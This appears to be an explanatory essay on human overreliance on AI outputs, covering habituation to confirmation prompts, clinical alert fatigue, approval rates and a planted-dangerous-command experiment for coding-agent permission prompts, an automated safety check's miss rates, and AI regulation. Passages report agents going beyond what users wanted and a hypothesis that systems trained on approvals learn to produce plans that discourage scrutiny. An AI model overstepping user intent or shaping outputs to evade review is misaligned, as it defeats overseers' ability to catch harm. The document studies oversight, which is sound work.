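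Raees and Papangelis note that most measures come from tasks where people accept or reject an answer that is plainly right or wrong, whereas people using generative AI can keep, cut or rewrite any part of the text. Scoring each statement separately solves this problem for figures and quotations, but it works less well for a summary's emphasis. A participant might leave every sentence correct and still give the colleague a misleading impression of the report.

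## Whether friction lasts in everyday use, and who should require it

A usability test takes an hour or two, but the manager may use her assistant every working day for years. A check that catches planted errors in the test could become a click she makes without thinking. Some researchers therefore doubt that interface guidelines alone can prevent overreliance, whether they recommend friction or easier checking. Users grow used to prompts and companies have reasons to remove them, so part of the protection has to come from work rules, training or the model itself.

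### How people grow used to a prompt

Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Suppose the assistant asks the manager to confirm the main cost figure before she forwards each summary, and one in 300 of these figures is wrong.

1. The first time, the prompt is new, so she opens the report and finds that the figure is right.
2. The next few checks turn out the same way. Each takes time and changes nothing.
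3. She learns that the prompt appears whether or not anything is wrong, and starts to confirm after a glance.
4. Confirming becomes part of forwarding, and she clicks before she has read the prompt.
5. A summary arrives with 4% where the report has 14%. The prompt looks the same as always, and she confirms.

At one summary per working day, she would go more than a year on average before seeing a wrong figure. Speeding up is partly sensible, since checking isn't worth much time if she never finds an error. But if she moves on to reports full of tables, which the assistant misreads more often, she will probably keep clicking at the same speed out of habit.

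People also click past prompts because they are tired or because too many prompts compete for their attention. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article on what AI designers can learn from aviation, cites a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. People who get too many prompts need fewer of them, while a redesigned prompt might regain the attention of someone who has stopped noticing the old one.

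### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software has long interrupted doctors when a new prescription may interact badly with another drug, or when a patient is due for a test. A doctor who dismisses the alert and carries on has overridden it. Overrides show that people can dismiss a warning they see many times a day, but they aren't a case of overreliance, because the doctor is rejecting the software's advice.

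Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite earlier findings that doctors override between 49% and 96% of alerts. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them, and received about 1,000 drug alerts a year and accepted almost none.

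Ancker and colleagues examined whether clinicians were overloaded or had become desensitised to alerts they had seen before. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder, and those who got more repeats for the same patient also accepted fewer. But when the clinics introduced six new reminders, acceptance did not decline over time. This favours overload, though clinicians may have been used to the format from the start because the system was already full of alerts. In another study they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

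A rarer and more specific alert can hold people's attention for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed a warning that a patient's genes affect how the body breaks down certain painkillers. The warning appeared 2,361 times between 2020 and 2024. Clinicians accepted 60% of these alerts in both the first year and the last, with no significant change in between. They accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had already had such a drug and about 96% of the others, which suggests they were considering the patient and not just clicking.

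Override rates can also make doctors look more careless than they are. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did so, they followed the advice in most of the recorded overrides. But they may have given whichever reason was quickest.

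The rates also vary widely. Doctors in another Saudi sample accepted between 71% and 78% of alerts, according to *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*. Ray and Wilson (2026) point out that researchers lack clear criteria for deciding when alert fatigue is present.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Coding agents provide more recent evidence. Anthropic's Claude Code, which writes and runs software, has traditionally asked users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", but gave no approval rate. Anthropic later reported that users approved 93% of requests, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97%, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

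As with other acceptance rates, a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove overreliance. If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous and the user refuses 30, those 30 could include all ten dangerous requests or none of them.

Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the agent's plans, 39% of which users reject. This shows that users do push back on some things. But a plan contains many decisions, so users have more to object to, and they may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds.

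Many users also remove the friction themselves. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Some of these users may have found another way to supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic analysis in which new users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of steps compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether users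 intervene at the right moments.

Measuring overreliance requires requests that are known to be bad. Anthropic therefore replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, so overreliance was about 86%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands when they appeared early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

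Habituation could explain the decline, but so could fatigue, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it used the result to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check. Even so, 86% is so high that developers working on their own code could be far more careful and still approve many dangerous commands.

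### Constant and selective friction

Friction can be constant, appearing before every action, or selective, appearing only before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or likely to be wrong. The hospital evidence favours selective friction, since people respond better to alerts when there are fewer of them and they repeat less often.

Designers can often identify high-stakes and irreversible actions in advance, such as deleting files, making payments and sending data outside the company. These actions are risky whether or not the AI has made a mistake. Designers can also limit the damage an agent can do, so that fewer actions need the user's permission. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to certain folders and servers, its staff saw 84% fewer permission prompts.

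Adding friction to outputs that are likely to be wrong requires a reliable way to identify them. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* proposes that systems use well-calibrated confidence to decide which outputs to show, hold back or mark as uncertain, but calls for more research on whether this helps. For the manager, a signal based on the model's confidence would fail if that confidence was as high for the 4% as for the correct figures. A rule that adds a check whenever she sends figures for the budget would still work, because it depends on what she is about to do.

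Anthropic's automated check shows how hard it is to make a good signal. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower review then clears some of them. Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first two rows below give the results, and the others apply them to a hypothetical set of 10,000 actions, 20 of them dangerous, in a product that asks a person about every flagged action.

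| | Ask about everything | Fast filter only | Filter and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 100% | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0% | 6.6% | 17% |
| Prompts the person sees | 10,000 | 867 | 57 |
| Dangerous actions among them | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Share of prompts with a real danger | 0.2% | 2% | 29% |

If people caught 14% of dangerous actions, as in the experiment with testers, asking them about every action would stop about three of the 20. With 57 prompts, they could stop as many by catching only about one in six of the dangerous actions they saw, and if they caught half, they would stop eight. People probably pay more attention when 29% of prompts are for dangerous actions than when 0.2% are, but Anthropic did not test this.

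But about three dangerous actions then go through with no prompt. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A good signal therefore has to reflect what the user wants as well as what the AI is doing. Users may also assume that an action is safe because no prompt appeared.

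### Why companies remove friction

Friction slows customers down. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check submit about 25% more code changes. The users who adopted it may have been more productive anyway, but a figure like this gives companies a strong commercial argument for removing prompts.

According to The Decoder, Anthropic has also advised policymakers against requiring approval for every action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This advice serves the company's interests, but its experiment supports the advice. Testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an outside firm, Apollo Research, attack the check with invented cases, and improvements reduced the share it missed from 12% to 7%.

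Removing a prompt that hardly anyone reads may therefore do little harm if something better replaces it. But a company that sees only high approval and faster work could remove a useful check just as confidently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how this could get worse. If developers train a system on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, the system may learn to produce confident, oversimplified plans that discourage scrutiny. This is a hypothesis, though it fits the evidence that people reward flattering answers.

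### Measures outside the interface

Ibrahim and colleagues group remedies by whether they change the model, the system around it or the user:

- **Model:** developers could change the training so that it rewards accurate expressions of uncertainty and penalises unwarranted confidence.
- **System:** designers could state the model's limits at the start and add friction at critical decisions.
- **User:** education could correct misconceptions and explain in plain language what a model tends to get wrong, since a benchmark score of 85% means little to most people.

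Improving the model helps even people who never check its output. If the assistant misread half as many tables, the manager would forward about half as many wrong figures at the same overreliance rate.

Mitchell and colleagues add measures for employers. Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have staff regularly work without AI so that they keep the skills to judge its output. They could drop targets that reward the volume of output, and avoid giving oversight to someone who benefits when the output is approved. They could also plant known errors, much as airlines inject faults into flight simulators, and retrain or rest the reviewers who miss them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to rate performance. They drew on research about automation and human behaviour, and did not test the package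 on people who oversee AI agents.

For the manager's summaries, a work rule might do more than another prompt. It could require the colleague who sets the budget to look up each figure in its source before using it. In the earlier example, colleagues did most of the work of fixing a wrong budget, so they have a stronger reason than the manager to check the figures.

### What law and professional advice require

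Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell and colleagues list the abilities overseers must have, including monitoring for anomalies, staying alert to automation bias, and interpreting and overriding outputs. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, but an assistant that summarises reports would usually fall outside the category. Amershi and colleagues also treated high-risk areas separately, leaving them to specialised guidelines.

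No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

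In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile on generative AI to accompany its framework for managing AI risks. The profile lists automation bias and over-reliance among the risks of people working with AI, and suggests actions that organisations can take voluntarily.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional body with over 3,000 members, also gives advice, though it words its recommendations as "must" and "shall". Its *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use* describes how people anchor on an AI's recommendation and become complacent. It recommends that systems show in real time how reliable they are, and that developers retrain users after each software update. It would also make developers liable for how their systems perform, because users often can't tell when a system is failing.

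For safety-critical uses, HFES recommends tests with representative users under realistic conditions. Developers would have to show that operators can detect the AI's failures and take over in time, even when distracted or not very alert.

| Instrument | Status | What it asks for | Result it asks developers to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Overseers who can stay aware of automation bias | No limit on wrong outputs accepted |
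| NIST profile | Voluntary | Attention to automation bias and over-reliance as risks | None |
| HFES statement | Advice | Training, real-time reliability information and user tests | Operators detect failures, in safety-critical uses |

Making people aware of automation bias is much easier than reducing it. Staff can take an employer's ten-minute course on the bias, pass a quiz, and still approve the next wrong output. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command. HFES asks for evidence of what operators do, which makes its advice stricter than the binding law on this point.

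### Why law and training still need a good interface

Defenders of interface design can reply that none of these measures works if the overseer has no practical way to check. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that regulation and education are necessary, but argue that both are limited without better measurement and design. Regulators can't enforce a rule against overreliance if nobody can tell where it is happening, and education achieves less when the product encourages overreliance.

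Suppose the manager's employer trains her to recognise automation bias and makes her sign that she has verified every figure. Without source links, checking a whole summary takes so long that she will probably sign without doing it, and the signature would then mainly help the employer blame her for the 4%. Links would make checking quick enough for her to follow the rule.

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They want better tools, including interfaces that group related actions for review, but argue that no interface can fully make up for a long shift or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. Source links would do little for the manager at the end of a day with forty summaries, and only her employer can change how many she gets.
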